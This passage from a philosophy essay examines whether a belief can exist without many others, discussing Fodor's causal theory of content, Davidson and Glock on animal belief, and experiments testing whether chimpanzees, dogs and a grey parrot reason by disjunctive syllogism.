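3. Imagine instead that small dogs in the dark stopped causing CAT, perhaps because Anna's night vision improved. Cats would go on causing it.
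4. So the link from dogs to CAT depends on the link from cats to CAT, but not the other way round.
5. CAT therefore means *cat*, and when a dog causes it Anna has made a mistake.

These steps refer to cats, dogs and causes, but not to Anna's other beliefs or to what CAT already means. If they work, they explain error without appealing to a web of beliefs.

Jones and colleagues think Fodor's test fails when two things are very hard to tell apart. Suppose Disney's special-effects team disguises a donkey so well that a man takes it for a horse even on careful inspection. He has clearly made a mistake. Under step 3, we imagine that disguised donkeys no longer cause his symbol HORSE. Since they look just like horses, the most likely explanation is that something has gone badly wrong with his eyes or brain. In that case, horses won't cause HORSE either. Because the two causal links break together,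 Fodor's test implies that HORSE means *horse or Disney donkey*, which would make the man's judgment correct.

Fodor's defenders could reply that the link can be broken in other ways. Jones might hear about the trick and ask for a blood test, so that disguised donkeys no longer fool him while horses still cause HORSE. This seems right, but it works only because Jones has other beliefs about Disney and blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more general argument that causal theories can get the right results only if they let a speaker's other commitments correct her first responses, in which case they are no longer atomistic. Jacob worries instead that saying false uses of a symbol depend on true ones just restates the distinction between true and false that Fodor was supposed to explain. Fodor may avoid this circularity by appealing to laws and causes, and Jacob leaves the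 question open. But even supporters of causal theories have not agreed on a solution to the problem of error, as the encyclopedia's 2026 revision notes.

### Could a creature with one belief be wrong?

Anna and Jones are complicated creatures, so imagine a simpler one, a shellfish with a single inner state, which occurs when a shadow falls on it and makes it close its shell. Both gulls and clouds cast shadows. Fodor's test does not let us say that the state means *gull* and that clouds cause mistakes. If the shellfish stopped responding to the shadows of gulls, it would presumably stop responding to those of clouds, but the reverse is equally true. Perhaps the state just means *shadow*, in which case the cloud causes no mistake. A knock on the shell might be a better example of error, if it produced the same state. But the shellfish could respond to knocks even if it had never responded to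 shadows, so its response to knocks does not depend on its response to shadows, and the state now seems to mean *shadow or knock*.

Many philosophers who favor causal theories appeal to biology here. Jacob lists Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Dretske among them. On their approach, a state means whatever the mechanism producing it has the function of detecting. If the shellfish has this mechanism because closing up saved its ancestors from gulls, then it makes an error when a cloud causes it to close, even though it has no other states to compare with this one. Fodor strongly objected to explaining content through evolution, but this approach allows for error in a creature with one state more easily than his own does.

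The biological standard of error may make belief too easy to have. A heart that fails to pump blood is failing at its function, but nobody thinks it has a false belief. A creature can therefore have a state that is wrong in the biological sense without believing anything. Davidson set a much higher standard, requiring a believer to understand that it might be mistaken. An intermediate requirement is that a creature be able to *correct* a mistake when it meets evidence against it. The dog that abandons the oak when it sees the cat in the maple seems to do this, whether or not it has any idea of error. The shellfish that opens again when the shadow passes is only responding to the light and does not revise anything. Correction requires at least two states, one of which can count against the other. If belief requires the capacity for correction, then no creature could have only one belief, though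 one could have very few.

A lone belief would also have fairly coarse content. Bilgrami uses Saul Kripke's example of Pierre, who grows up in Paris and learns from his nanny that "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English there, and comes to think that London is not pretty, without realising that it is the city he calls Londres. If the content of his beliefs depended only on which city they were about, Pierre would be contradicting himself, even though he reasons well. Bilgrami thinks he does not contradict himself, because he has two conceptions of London, which differ in the inferences he draws from them.

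Fodor answered that Pierre has two mental symbols for one city, and that symbols, like words, can differ without differing in content. But Bilgrami points out that the puzzle can arise with a single name. Someone may hear of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician without realising that they were the same man. We could say that this person has two hidden symbols, but our only evidence would be how they reason. A mind with one belief would do no such reasoning. Its belief could be about London, but nothing would make it a belief about London under one conception rather than another. Davidson took sensitivity to such differences as a mark of belief, whereas an atomist has to treat it as a feature of larger minds.

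"Two-factor" theories, which Senor (1992) defends in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*, combine the two approaches. Causal links determine what in the world a thought is about, and inferential role determines how the thinker conceives of it. Fodor objected that nothing would keep the two factors aligned, so a thought's causes could give it the truth condition that dogs are animals while its inferential role gave it the truth condition that grass is purple. Senor replies that this misdescribes the theories. In Ned Block's version, for example, neither factor is a complete content that could conflict with the other, and both are needed to determine what someone believes. On that version, an isolated state causally linked to cats would lack the inferential role that a belief's content also requires.

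### Concepts that need inference

Louise Antony has proposed a view, weak sociabilism, that accepts much of the holist's case but keeps atomism about content. She distinguishes what a creature must be like to *have* a concept from what makes it that concept rather than another, two questions that Fodor and LePore's vocabulary does not separate. Her example is democracy. Democracies have no characteristic look or smell, and she suggests that only something capable of inference could become selectively sensitive to them. People recognise a democracy by inferring this from such things as how its elections go and whether the losers leave office. So nobody could have the concept of democracy and no others. But what makes it the concept of *democracy* may still be its link with democracies, rather than its connections with the concepts of an election or a law.

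On this view, whether a belief can stand alone depends on the belief. Beliefs about democracy cannot, but beliefs about redness perhaps can, if a creature can detect red things without inferring anything. Atomists can also agree that Mrs T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. They can explain that she had relied on her beliefs about death and killing to tell assassinations from other events, so losing those beliefs broke the link between her thoughts and assassinations. This explanation does not require those beliefs to have been part of the content of her belief about McKinley.

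Fodor said something similar about protons, which nobody can see. In the kind of case he imagined, protons leave a red trace on a photographic plate, the trace causes a physicist to have a symbol for a red squiggle, and she gets from there to PROTON. He allowed that she makes this last step by inference from her theory of physics, but he thought PROTON means *proton* simply because protons reliably cause it, whatever the steps in between. On his view, someone with crazy theories about protons could still be thinking about them.

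Jones and colleagues test this with a story about an island whose people believe in many gods. A proton detector washes ashore, and its red light comes on whenever a proton hits it. The chief priest announces that the light is a sign of Jaf, a witty, mischievous god. From then on, protons reliably cause the islanders to think of Jaf. Fodor's condition seems to imply that "Jaf" now means *proton*, which is very hard to believe. Antony's view may face the same difficulty, because the islanders' sensitivity to protons also depends on inference. It seems natural to exclude Jaf by saying that the islanders infer the wrong sorts of things about him. But then the inferences help determine what the concept is, rather than just being a means of having it.

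### The first belief

If no belief can exist without others, it is hard to see how anyone comes to have beliefs at all. A newborn presumably has none, and a few years later the child has a great many. If she acquired them one at a time, she must at some point have had exactly one, which holists say is impossible.

The argument assumes that a state must be a belief from the moment it appears. But a state might become a belief later, just as a first child becomes a sibling only when the second is born. A baby might acquire a state on Monday that responds to cats, and others over the following weeks that respond to trees and to things being out of reach. Once these began to work together, all of them might become beliefs at once, including the one from Monday, so no belief would have come first.

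Ludwig Wittgenstein described the beginning of belief in much this way in *On Certainty*, a set of notes from the last eighteen months of his life. In section 141 he wrote that when we first begin to believe anything, we believe a whole system of propositions rather than a single one, adding, "Light dawns gradually over the whole." The surrounding sections explain how this might happen with a child, who learns judgments together with their connections to other judgments, and learns to believe things by learning to act on them. She also acquires some beliefs without being taught them. When she hears that somebody climbed a mountain many years ago, she swallows, in Wittgenstein's phrase, the belief that the mountain existed then along with what she is told.

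This answers the objection that beliefs would have to arrive either one at a time or all at once, but it doesn't explain what a half-formed belief is. Davidson thought this might be impossible to say. In *The Emergence of Thought*, he observed that both our species and each child pass from a stage without thought to a stage with it, and that to describe how thought emerges we would have to describe the stages in between. He could not do this by listing the basic features of thought in the order they arrive, since he held that they depend on one another. He also thought that we lack the words to describe a half-formed mind, as we do for simple animals.

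The difficulty is greater for strict holists than for moderate ones. Michael Dummett raised a related objection, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if every word depended for its meaning on all the others, nobody could learn any part of a language before mastering the whole. A strict holist can reply that the learner always has a complete language of her own, which changes with each new word, but then it is hard to say that she is gradually learning *ours*. A moderate holist, who thinks a belief needs only a few related ones, has less to explain, because a small group of states could begin to work together fairly early in life.

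Atomists also have trouble explaining how we first acquire concepts. Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* that to learn a concept, one must form a hypothesis about which things it applies to, and that nobody can do this without already being able to represent those things. According to Antony, this argument led Fodor to conclude that almost all our concepts are innate. Her paper *Not rational, but not brutely causal either* (2020) discusses his related claim that we acquire concepts through a brute causal process and not by reasoning. If that were true, it would be puzzling that people usually get the concept of a doorknob from encountering doorknobs and not from something unrelated. Antony suggests a third kind of process, which is not reasoning but still makes it intelligible why a certain experience produces a certain concept. A process like this might also help holists, who need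 to explain how a baby gets from states that are not yet beliefs to states that are.

The idea of a first belief can be coherent even if belief has no sharp boundaries. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about sameness of belief, using the example of echidnas (spiny egg-laying mammals). The further back we trace an echidna's ancestors, the less like echidnas they are, and no generation was the first to contain one, but biologists still find the category useful. If belief develops in the same way, a child partway through the process has several states that are each partly like beliefs, rather than one complete belief and nothing else. These states become more like beliefs together.

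## How many other beliefs does a belief need, according to Glock?

If a child's early states become beliefs together, some number of them must be enough. Davidson's examples suggest that this number is large, since they include beliefs about what trees need and whether trees burn. In *Animals, Thoughts and Concepts* (2000) and *Animal Minds: Conceptual Problems*, the philosopher Hans-Johann Glock argues that a small number can be enough.

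Glock was answering lingualism, his name for the view that only creatures with language have thoughts. Couto describes two alternatives that Glock set against it. Mentalists think that animals' thoughts differ from ours only in degree, while the intermediate position, which Glock preferred, is that animals can have thoughts, but only simple ones. Glock called Davidson the most important contemporary lingualist but believed that Davidson's own reflections pointed towards the intermediate position.

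### Four principles about consequences

Davidson held that a belief's logical relations are part of what makes it the belief it is. But every proposition entails infinitely many others, and nobody thinks of them all. Glock distinguished four principles about what a creature must believe, or be able to believe, if it believes that p. B(p) again means that the creature believes that p, p ⊨ q means that p entails q, and ◇ means "can". The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", ∀q means "for every q", and ∃q means "for at least one q".

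- **(A)** It believes everything that p entails: B(p) → ∀q[(p ⊨ q) → B(q)]
- **(B)** It can believe everything that p entails: B(p) → ∀q[(p ⊨ q) → ◇B(q)]
- **(C)** It can believe something that p entails: B(p) → ∃q[(p ⊨ q) ∧ ◇B(q)]
- **(D)** It can believe, of something that p entails, that p entails it: B(p) → ∃q[(p ⊨ q) ∧ ◇B(p ⊨ q)]

Euclid's axioms show that (A) is false of people. They entail that a regular seventeen-sided polygon can be constructed with only a ruler and compasses, but mathematicians did not know this until Gauss proved it in 1796. If (A) were true, nobody before Gauss would have believed the axioms. Greater intelligence would not help much. Cherniak (1981) points out in *Minimal Rationality* that even a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy, and all the time until the heat death of the universe, would have limited memory and computing time. A dog that thinks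 the cat is in the oak fails to meet (A) too, but this cannot show that dogs have no beliefs unless people's failure to meet (A) shows that they have none either.

Principle (B) allows for people who have not worked out the consequences of their beliefs. But there are some consequences they cannot grasp. Hoek's *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* repeats Robert Stalnaker's example of King William, who believed that he could avoid war with France. This entails that he could avoid nuclear war with France, which William could not believe because he had no concept of nuclear war. Euclid's axioms also entail theorems too long for anyone to read in a lifetime.

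Read strictly, (B) excludes people as well as dogs. A defender of (B) might reply that William could have held the belief if someone had explained nuclear weapons to him, and that people could grasp the longest theorems if they had better memories and lived long enough. But if "can" covers what a creature could do with new concepts and a better memory, it is no longer clear that a dog cannot believe that trees burn, so (B) may exclude neither dogs nor people.

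Principle (C) is much easier to satisfy. A pupil who accepts Euclid's axioms can also believe the first proposition of the *Elements*, that one can construct an equilateral triangle on any line. A dog that thinks the cat is in the oak can presumably think that something is in the oak, or that the cat is up there somewhere. It doesn't need to know that the oak is a plant.

Principle (D) is harder to assess, because believing that one thing entails another might involve a lot or a little. A pupil who follows Euclid's proof can believe that the axioms entail the first proposition. If such a belief requires the concept of entailment, few small children and no dogs could have one. But people reason long before they can think about entailment, and, as Dennett pointed out, reasoning cannot rest on a further belief about every step. On a less demanding reading, believing that p entails q is just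 being ready to treat q as settled once p is, which a dog might do.

Glock concluded that the strong principles are false of people as well as of animals, and that the weak ones allow animals to have beliefs. Davidson could agree about (A) and (B), since he never required perfect rationality. They disagree mainly about the general beliefs that Davidson thought a believer must have in addition to being logically coherent.

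### Must a dog know that trees burn?

Glock denies that a believer must know, for example, that trees burn. Someone who had never heard of a burning tree could still believe that a cat had run up a tree. Davidson would have agreed about this particular belief, since he said there was no fixed list of required beliefs. Glock disputes Davidson's further claim that a believer needs many beliefs of this kind. On Glock's view, webs of belief vary in size. A forester has many beliefs connected with the oak, Anna has fewer, and her nephew may have only a handful.

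A dog's web of beliefs might include that cats run up things like the oak in front of it, that dogs cannot follow them, and that what goes up usually comes down again. These beliefs are general, because they concern more than that one oak. They are also useful to the dog in a way that a belief about soil would not be.

A lingualist can object that none of these beliefs is about *trees*, since they would apply equally well to telegraph poles if cats climbed them. So the dog may believe only that the cat has gone up one of the tall things that cats climb. Glock could answer that the dog's belief has the same content as Anna's, though the dog knows much less about trees. Jackman's holism allows this in principle, because he thinks different sets of beliefs can fix the same content, but a dog's beliefs may be too unlike Anna's to do so.

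It is safer to accept that the contents differ and that "tree" is just the nearest word we have. The dog would still have a belief, and it would still be false, since the cat is up a different tall thing. Even if Davidson was right that a belief about trees requires general beliefs about them, it follows only that the dog does not share *our* belief. He needed another argument to show that the dog has no belief.

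### Numbers on football shirts

Glock admits that our reports of animal beliefs are somewhat incongruous, because the words we use for them have connections that go well beyond anything in the animal's life. He compares this with the numbers on football shirts. If one player wears 5 and another wears 10, the second is not twice the first in any respect, and nobody would add the numbers up. Most of arithmetic doesn't apply to shirt numbers, but it is still true that the second player is number 10.

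When we say that Anna believes the cat is in the oak, we expect her to accept that it is in a tree and that it would be in danger if the tree caught fire. When we say the same of a dog, we drop most of these expectations. Glock holds that we can do this without saying anything false. This helps explain why people keep talking about what dogs believe even though they are uncomfortable when asked whether the dog thinks the cat is in a plant.

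But the comparison implies more than Glock needs to concede. A shirt number only distinguishes one player from another. If belief reports about dogs worked like that, they would only label the dog's states, and we would learn nothing from them about what the dog infers. Davidson could accept such labels, since he agreed that talk of animal beliefs is useful. Glock thinks that a dog with a belief can also believe something that follows from it, so his account must keep some of the connections between beliefs.

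Temperatures in degrees Celsius are a better model, because only part of arithmetic applies to them. A day at 20 degrees is hotter than a day at 10, and the difference is the same as that between 20 and 30, but the first day is not twice as hot as the second. Similarly, a dog's belief might have some of the inferential role of Anna's without having all of it. How many other beliefs the dog needs then depends on which inferences its belief shares with Anna's.

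### Does (C) exclude a mind with one belief?

Glock takes (C) to exclude a creature with a single belief, but as it stands it doesn't, because every proposition entails itself. A creature that believes that the cat is in the oak can believe what this entails, namely that the cat is in the oak. It therefore satisfies (C), with q the same as p, even if it could never believe anything else. Every possible believer satisfies (C) in this way.

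Hoek makes a closely related point about rules of rational belief. Anyone who believes p has already drawn the "inference" from p to p, so a rule that people should believe the direct consequences of their beliefs is trivial unless it covers other inferences too. Requiring q to be different from p, the obvious repair to (C), would still allow the inference from p to "p and p", which is a different sentence. Cherniak imagines someone who only ever deduces "p and p", "(p and p) and p" and so on from what he believes, and denies that this person has any beliefs.

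We can exclude these cases by requiring that q be weaker than p, so that p entails q but q does not entail p. "Something is in the oak" is weaker than "the cat is in the oak". But so is "the cat is in the oak or the moon is made of cheese", and so is any truth of logic, such as "it is either raining or not raining". Being able to believe one of these as well as p would not give a creature much of a web of beliefs.

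So q must also have the right subject matter. Hoek's own theory suggests how to put this, because he treats beliefs as answers to questions and thinks that their subject matter connects them. The belief that the cat is in the oak answers the question where the cat is, and in doing so it also settles whether anything is in the oak. It has nothing to do with what the moon is made of. We then get the following principle:

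- **(C\*)** If a creature believes that p, it can believe some q which p entails, which does not entail p, which is not a truth of logic, and which concerns only what p concerns.

This has some force because it excludes a creature capable of only one belief, but it does not exclude a creature that currently has only one. A dog could believe that the cat is in the oak and be able to believe that something is in the oak without yet believing it. Because (C) and (C\*) use the word "can", they concern which beliefs a creature is able to have, not how many it has at a time. That may be all Glock wants, but it is weaker than Davidson's claim that one belief requires many others.

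Replacing "can believe" with "believes" makes the principle too strong. Suppose that every belief required the creature actually to have a weaker belief of this kind:

1. If it believes that the cat is in the oak, it must also have a weaker belief, say that the cat is in a tree.
2. That belief requires a weaker one again, perhaps that the cat is off the ground, and so on.
3. The series can never return to an earlier belief. If it did, a later belief would entail an earlier one, and so would not be weaker than it after all.
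4. A creature with finitely many beliefs would eventually come to one with nothing weaker below it, and this belief would break the rule.

If every belief requires a weaker one, a creature must have infinitely many beliefs to have any, so a small web of beliefs is impossible.

Counting beliefs also raises a problem. Hoek quotes Stephen Yablo's remark that anybody who believes "p and q" already believes p. If believing something includes believing consequences as close as this, then a creature with one complicated belief has several beliefs, and even an atomist could accept that beliefs come in groups. A second belief should count only if the creature could have it without the first. For example, a dog that hears rustling might believe that something is in the oak without believing that it is the cat.

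Relations other than entailment avoid the infinite series because they can run both ways. The belief that the cat is in the maple counts against the belief that it is in the oak, and vice versa. Beliefs can also support each other as evidence. One might therefore require that each of a creature's beliefs be related by support or conflict to at least one of its other beliefs. The creature would also have to respond to this relation by becoming more or less sure of one belief when it changed its mind about the other. Two beliefs would be enough, since a dog might believe that the cat is in the oak and that the smell at the foot of the oak is fresh, and begin to doubt one if it gave up the other.

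This does exclude a single belief, but only because it explicitly requires a belief to be accompanied by others. An atomist will want a reason to accept that requirement. Glock's argument that behaviour never shows just one belief gives her a reason, but it is a separate argument about evidence for belief, and (C) adds nothing to it.

### Useful inferences

Cherniak offers a different way to decide how much reasoning a believer must do. He begins with Sherlock Holmes, whose opponent has hidden a photograph in a room. Holmes has Watson throw in a smoke bomb and shout "fire", then watches her run to fetch the photograph. Holmes can predict what she will do because he supposes that she wants to keep the photograph and that she believes fire would destroy it.

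If a theory didn't require believers to draw any conclusions, it couldn't be used to make such predictions. If it required them to do everything that seems appropriate given their beliefs and desires, no human being would count as a believer, because people forget things and run out of time. Cherniak concludes that a believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful given its beliefs and desires. Suppose a woman living below a dam wants to stay alive, and believes that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. Cherniak thinks that if she never drew useful conclusions, such as that the dam will break, she would not really have these beliefs.

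This is a better test than (C) because it requires a creature to use its beliefs. The man who keeps deducing "p and p" fails it, since these conclusions do not help him get anything he wants. Cherniak adds that a believer must not do too many things that are inappropriate given its beliefs and desires. Otherwise, a creature that moved at random would eventually do something appropriate to any beliefs we attributed to it.

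The test also doesn't require language. If beliefs and desires cause an appropriate action in the right way, Cherniak counts this as concluding that the action is desirable, and he says that a young child without language can do it. A dog that waits under a tree because it wants the cat and thinks the cat is up there would qualify for the same reason. Cherniak also denies that a believer must always reason about which inferences are worth making, because that would lead to a regress. A believer can acquire the habit of making useful inferences through natural selection or learning.

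Cherniak doesn't say how many beliefs his condition requires. The woman below the dam needs at least three, including the belief that she is below it. But a creature that wants food, believes there is some on its left and turns left apparently meets the condition with one belief and one conclusion about what to do. It is debatable whether that conclusion is a second belief. Cherniak offers the condition as necessary for belief and leaves open whether it is sufficient, so meeting it does not prove that the creature believes anything.

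Hoek shows that a modest condition can be stronger than it looks if belief contents are just sets of possible situations, so that logically equivalent propositions are the same thing to believe. Suppose that anyone who believes "p and q" must also believe q, which seems hard to deny. If p entails q, then p is equivalent to "p and q", so someone who believes p also believes "p and q", and therefore believes q. On this theory of content, a natural rule about "and" thus leads back to principle (A), which requires people to believe all the consequences of each thing they believe. To avoid this, a moderate holist needs to distinguish contents more finely, as Hoek does by tying them to questions.

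### Families of concepts

Other philosophers have stated the minimum in terms of concepts. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke holds that the conditions for possessing a concept make it the concept it is. To possess the concept *and*, for example, a thinker must find the inference from "p and q" to "p" compelling. Some concepts form what Peacocke calls a local holism, a family of concepts that a thinker can only come to possess together. Mass and force in Newton's physics are a plausible example, since it is hard to see how anyone could understand one without the other. But a physicist can understand both without knowing anything about democracy or cats.

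Local holism fits well with Glock's claim that some beliefs need more surrounding beliefs than others. A belief about mass would need a fairly large number of them, while a belief about something red might need very few. But local holism doesn't guarantee that every belief needs others, because it doesn't require every concept to belong to a family of concepts.

Fodor objected to the whole approach in *Unpacking a dog*, published in the London Review of Books. He thought Peacocke should have explained how a concept represents things rather than what it takes to possess one. Antony's example of democracy depends on the same distinction. Fodor's objection matters a great deal to the question of what fixes content, but less to the question of how many beliefs a creature must have, because possessing a concept could require a web of beliefs even if the web did not determine what the concept was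 about.

Gareth Evans proposed a different kind of measure in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). According to his generality constraint, someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for any other property G that she can think about, and that *b* is F, for any other thing *b* that she can think about. Evans restricted this to combinations that make sense. So if a thinker has concepts of *m* things and *n* properties, and every combination of them makes sense, she must be able to have *m* × *n* thoughts.

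For instance, if a dog has concepts of the cat, its ball and its owner, and of being in the oak, in the house, in the car and in the garden, it should be able to think of any of the three as being in any of the four places, which makes twelve thoughts. A fourth thing would add four more. A dog that could think of the cat only as in the oak and of the ball only as in the house would not meet the constraint, even if it reliably found them there. The dog must be able to have all these thoughts, but it need not believe any particular one of them.

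With one thing and one property, a single thought satisfies the constraint, since 1 × 1 = 1, so the constraint has the same gap as (C). But we could hardly say that such a thought had two parts. We have a reason to think that a dog's thought combines *the cat* with *in the oak* if the dog can also think of the ball in the oak and the cat in the house. If a state never shared a part with any other, nothing would distinguish thinking that the cat is in the oak from responding to the whole scene at once.

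Glock might not accept Evans's constraint for all beliefs. As Pfisterer, Rathgeb and Schmidt explain in *Wittgenstein and Beyond* (2023), a collection of essays on his work, he holds that animals can have thoughts without concepts, and concepts without language. On this view, we can use a whole sentence to report what a dog thinks without implying that the dog has a concept for each word. The constraint would then apply only to creatures that think with concepts.

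This makes simple beliefs easier to attribute, but it makes (C\*) harder to explain. Anna presumably gets from "the cat is in the oak" to "something is in the oak" by replacing one part of her thought and keeping the rest. If the dog's thought has no such parts, something else must enable the dog to have the second thought. Its behaviour might show that it can have that thought, for example if it searches the oak differently when it has seen the cat than when it has only heard a noise. Glock can then ascribe both thoughts to the dog without saying how it gets from one to the other.

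### Where Glock's critics disagree

Glock has since made his target, lingualism, more precise. In a 2013 paper, also titled *Animal Minds* like the earlier work, he describes it as the claim that beliefs, desires and intentions require language on purely conceptual grounds. "Language" here means public languages such as English, not an inner language of thought. He also stopped using the term "propositional attitudes", which he considers misguided. In *Agency, intelligence and reasons in animals* (2019), Glock went further and argued that higher animals act intelligently and for reasons.

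According to Keil's *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, Glock thinks that a person's reason for taking an umbrella is that it is raining, not that she believes it is raining. Likewise, a dog's reason for waiting under a tree could be that the cat is up there, so the dog would not have to think about its own state of mind. Keil replies that Glock also describes these reasons as facts as the agent sees them, so the agent must still believe them. Keil seems right. Glock's account of reasons may show that an animal acting for a reason needs no beliefs about beliefs, but it does not reduce the number of ordinary beliefs the animal needs.

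Keil also thinks Glock faces a version of the question he puts to lingualists. Glock's main test for rationality in animals is whether their behaviour is flexible and responds to changing circumstances, and he thinks some higher animals pass. Keil asks where in evolution this flexibility began. If crows have enough of it and fruit flies do not, there will be borderline cases in between. Keil does not conclude that the difference is unreal. Some people are clearly bald and others are not, even though baldness does not begin at an exact number of hairs. Likewise, a creature can clearly have a small web of beliefs even if such webs have no precise minimum size. But Glock still has to explain what makes a case clear, and he cannot do this by the number of beliefs alone, because we have to decide that a creature has beliefs before we can count them.

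Glock holds that plants merely process information and do not behave. In her contribution to *Wittgenstein and Beyond*, Helen Steward argues that the way he draws this distinction does not justify denying that plants behave, and that some plants might even count as agents on his other principles. She is discussing agency rather than the web of beliefs, but moderate holists have a similar problem. The fewer beliefs they require of a believer, the more they must rely on something other than the number of beliefs to exclude creatures that nobody thinks have any. They could require useful inference, as Cherniak does, or the ability to correct a mistake.

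Maria Alvarez, as Pfisterer and colleagues report, doubts that the behaviour Glock describes is good evidence for beliefs. She argues that one can explain it without supposing that animals are aware *that* things are a certain way, and that Glock underestimates how complex the abilities he ascribes to them would have to be. A dog might perceive the cat, want it and run to the tree without taking it to be a fact that the cat is there. If so, there would be no content for a web of beliefs to support. Markus Wild is more sympathetic, but he thinks Glock needs help from biology to determine what animals' states are about. This gap is serious if the dog's web is small, because a few beliefs about climbing and chasing don't settle whether the dog is thinking about trees or about tall things that cats climb.

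In *Logic and the Boundaries of Animal Mentality* (2023), Hanoch Ben-Yami looks to logic for the difference between people and animals. He argues that children show a command of logical concepts in their second or third year, and that no animal has yet shown one. If he is right, animals may fail (D) when it requires a concept of entailment. They could still satisfy (C\*), which requires only that a dog be able to believe something weaker, and make the kind of useful inferences Cherniak describes.

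## Do animals without language draw the inferences that a small web requires?

Glock's reply to Davidson works only if some animals draw conclusions from what they already believe. More than 2,000 years ago, the Stoic logician Chrysippus described what looks like an example, which Engelmann, Haux and colleagues (2022) retell in *Do chimpanzees reason logically?* A dog chasing a rabbit comes to a fork with three paths. She sniffs the first two, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing it.

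She may have reasoned that the rabbit took one of the three paths, that it didn't take the first or the middle one, and that it must therefore have taken the third. Logicians call this argument (A or B; not A; therefore B) a disjunctive syllogism. But she may just have learned from earlier chases that running on after two failures often leads to prey. Or her attention may have shifted from two uninteresting paths to the only one left, without her having a view about where the rabbit was. She takes the third path in every case, but the missing scent on the other two made her surer about the third only if she reasoned. According to Engelmann and colleagues, Chrysippus himself eventually decided that the dog was doing something simpler than reasoning.

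Psychologists have tried something similar with real dogs. *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot?* (Pepperberg, Gray and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2001 experiment by Watson and colleagues, in which dogs and five-year-old children watched someone carry a toy behind three barriers in turn and come out empty-handed. The dogs and children then searched for the toy, which was not behind any of the barriers. A searcher who grows surer of the third barrier after ruling out two should reach it faster. The children did speed up, but the dogs slowed down, as though they were losing interest.

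Chimpanzees did little better in a test that Call and Carpenter published the same year. One of three tubes held food, and the apes could lean over and look into each before choosing. After finding two tubes empty, they chose the third without looking 13.9% of the time, hardly more than the 12.5% after finding only one empty. But an ape might work out where the food is and still check, as people check that they have locked a door. A chimpanzee called Sherman seems to have checked less when he could infer where the food was. In an experiment from *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools*, he fetched a tool for inspecting containers less often after seeing four empty containers than after seeing one. Two other chimpanzees did not show this pattern.

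### Two cups

Much of the evidence comes from a simpler test that Josep Call published in 2004. An experimenter hides food under one of two cups, lifts the empty one, and lets the animal choose. Engelmann and colleagues repeated this with 16 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda, who chose the other cup 95% of the time. Schubiger, Fichtel and Mulcahy (2026), in *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring*, list capuchin monkeys, baboons, dogs, pigs, goats and grey parrots among the other animals that have passed some version of the test.

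Some experimenters shake the empty cup instead of lifting it. As *Understanding of and reasoning about object–object relationships in long-tailed macaques?* explains, the animal must then infer from the silence that this cup is empty, and from its being empty that the food is in the other. Several species can make one such inference but fail when they need two. Jones and Call (2025) report in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* that Call's great apes also succeeded with shaken cups.

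An animal could pass the ordinary test just by avoiding a cup it has seen to be empty. In 2022, Call checked for this with three cups. He hid food in one of two cups behind a barrier and left the third in plain view. He then removed one of the two, showed the apes what was in it, and let them choose between the remaining cups. When he removed the empty cup, they preferred the other one from behind the barrier. When he removed the cup with the food, they had no preference. Apes that were only avoiding an empty cup would have had no preference in either case.

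The strategy psychologists call "maybe A, maybe B" is harder to exclude. An animal using it treats each cup as a place where food might be, but does not connect the two. When it sees that cup A is empty, it stops considering A and goes to B, the only candidate left. An animal that reasons raises its estimate of the probability that food is in B from ½ to 1, while this one leaves its estimate unchanged. Both choose B, so the two-cup test cannot distinguish them. The difference matters for Glock because, in the animal that does not reason, learning about one cup has no effect on what it thinks about the other, and an atomist could accept two such states.

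Call's three-cup test gives some evidence of a connection, since apes that saw the food removed no longer favoured the neighbouring cup. But the apes could have been tracking a single piece of food and stopped looking when it was gone.

### Four cups

Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey designed a better test for children in 2016. They hid one sticker in cup A or B and another in cup C or D, and then showed the child that A was empty. A child who connects A with B now knows that B has a sticker, while C and D each have an even chance. A child who thinks "maybe here, maybe there" has three equally likely cups to choose from and should choose B a third of the time. Pepperberg and colleagues report that children of two and a half chose B 36% of the time, which is no better than chance, while three-year-olds chose it 58% of the time and five-year-olds 76%.

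Children might also pass by choosing the cup next to the one the experimenter has just handled. To test this, Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw sometimes showed the children a sticker in A and removed it. Since each pair has only one sticker, B must then be empty, and the child should go to the other pair. Of the children they tested, only the five-year-olds did this reliably. The table shows how often animals using different strategies should choose correctly, alongside the results for chimpanzees.

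| How the animal chooses | Two cups, one shown empty: chooses the other | Four cups, one shown empty: chooses its partner | Four cups, food removed from one: chooses the other pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws the right conclusion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Maybe here, maybe there" | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| Goes to the cup next to the one just handled | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Makes one guess per pair and treats it as fact | 100% | 50% | about 100% |
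| Chimpanzees tested by Engelmann and colleagues | 95% | 48% | 85% |

The best result so far comes from Griffin, a 20-year-old grey parrot who had learned English words for objects and colours but none for "or" or "not". Pepperberg and colleagues gave him three rounds of 16 trials in which they showed him that one of the four cups was empty. He chose the cup paired with it 15, 13 and 15 times, a better record than the five-year-olds'. They attribute his failure in some 60 earlier trials to a preference for green and an injured foot.

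Those earlier trials could have taught him to choose the cup next to the empty one. Rewards can teach animals habits that look very much like reasoning. *Popperian Dogs* (2026) describes squirrel monkeys that learned to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. When they were first offered B and D together, they nearly always chose B, as if they had worked out the order. But B had often appeared with A, which always brought a reward, and D with E, which never did, so B may simply have acquired better associations.

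To find out whether Griffin was choosing the cup next to the empty one out of habit, Pepperberg and colleagues mixed in eight trials in which they hid a nut on one side only and showed him an empty cup on the other. He never chose the cup next to the empty one. He chose the side with the nut six times and the cup he had just seen empty twice. In eight later trials, they hid a nut on one side and a Skittle, which he liked better, on the other, and showed him the empty cup on the nut's side. He could choose a certain nut or an even chance of a Skittle. He gambled five times and took the nut three times, although in ordinary trials he almost always chose the certain cup.

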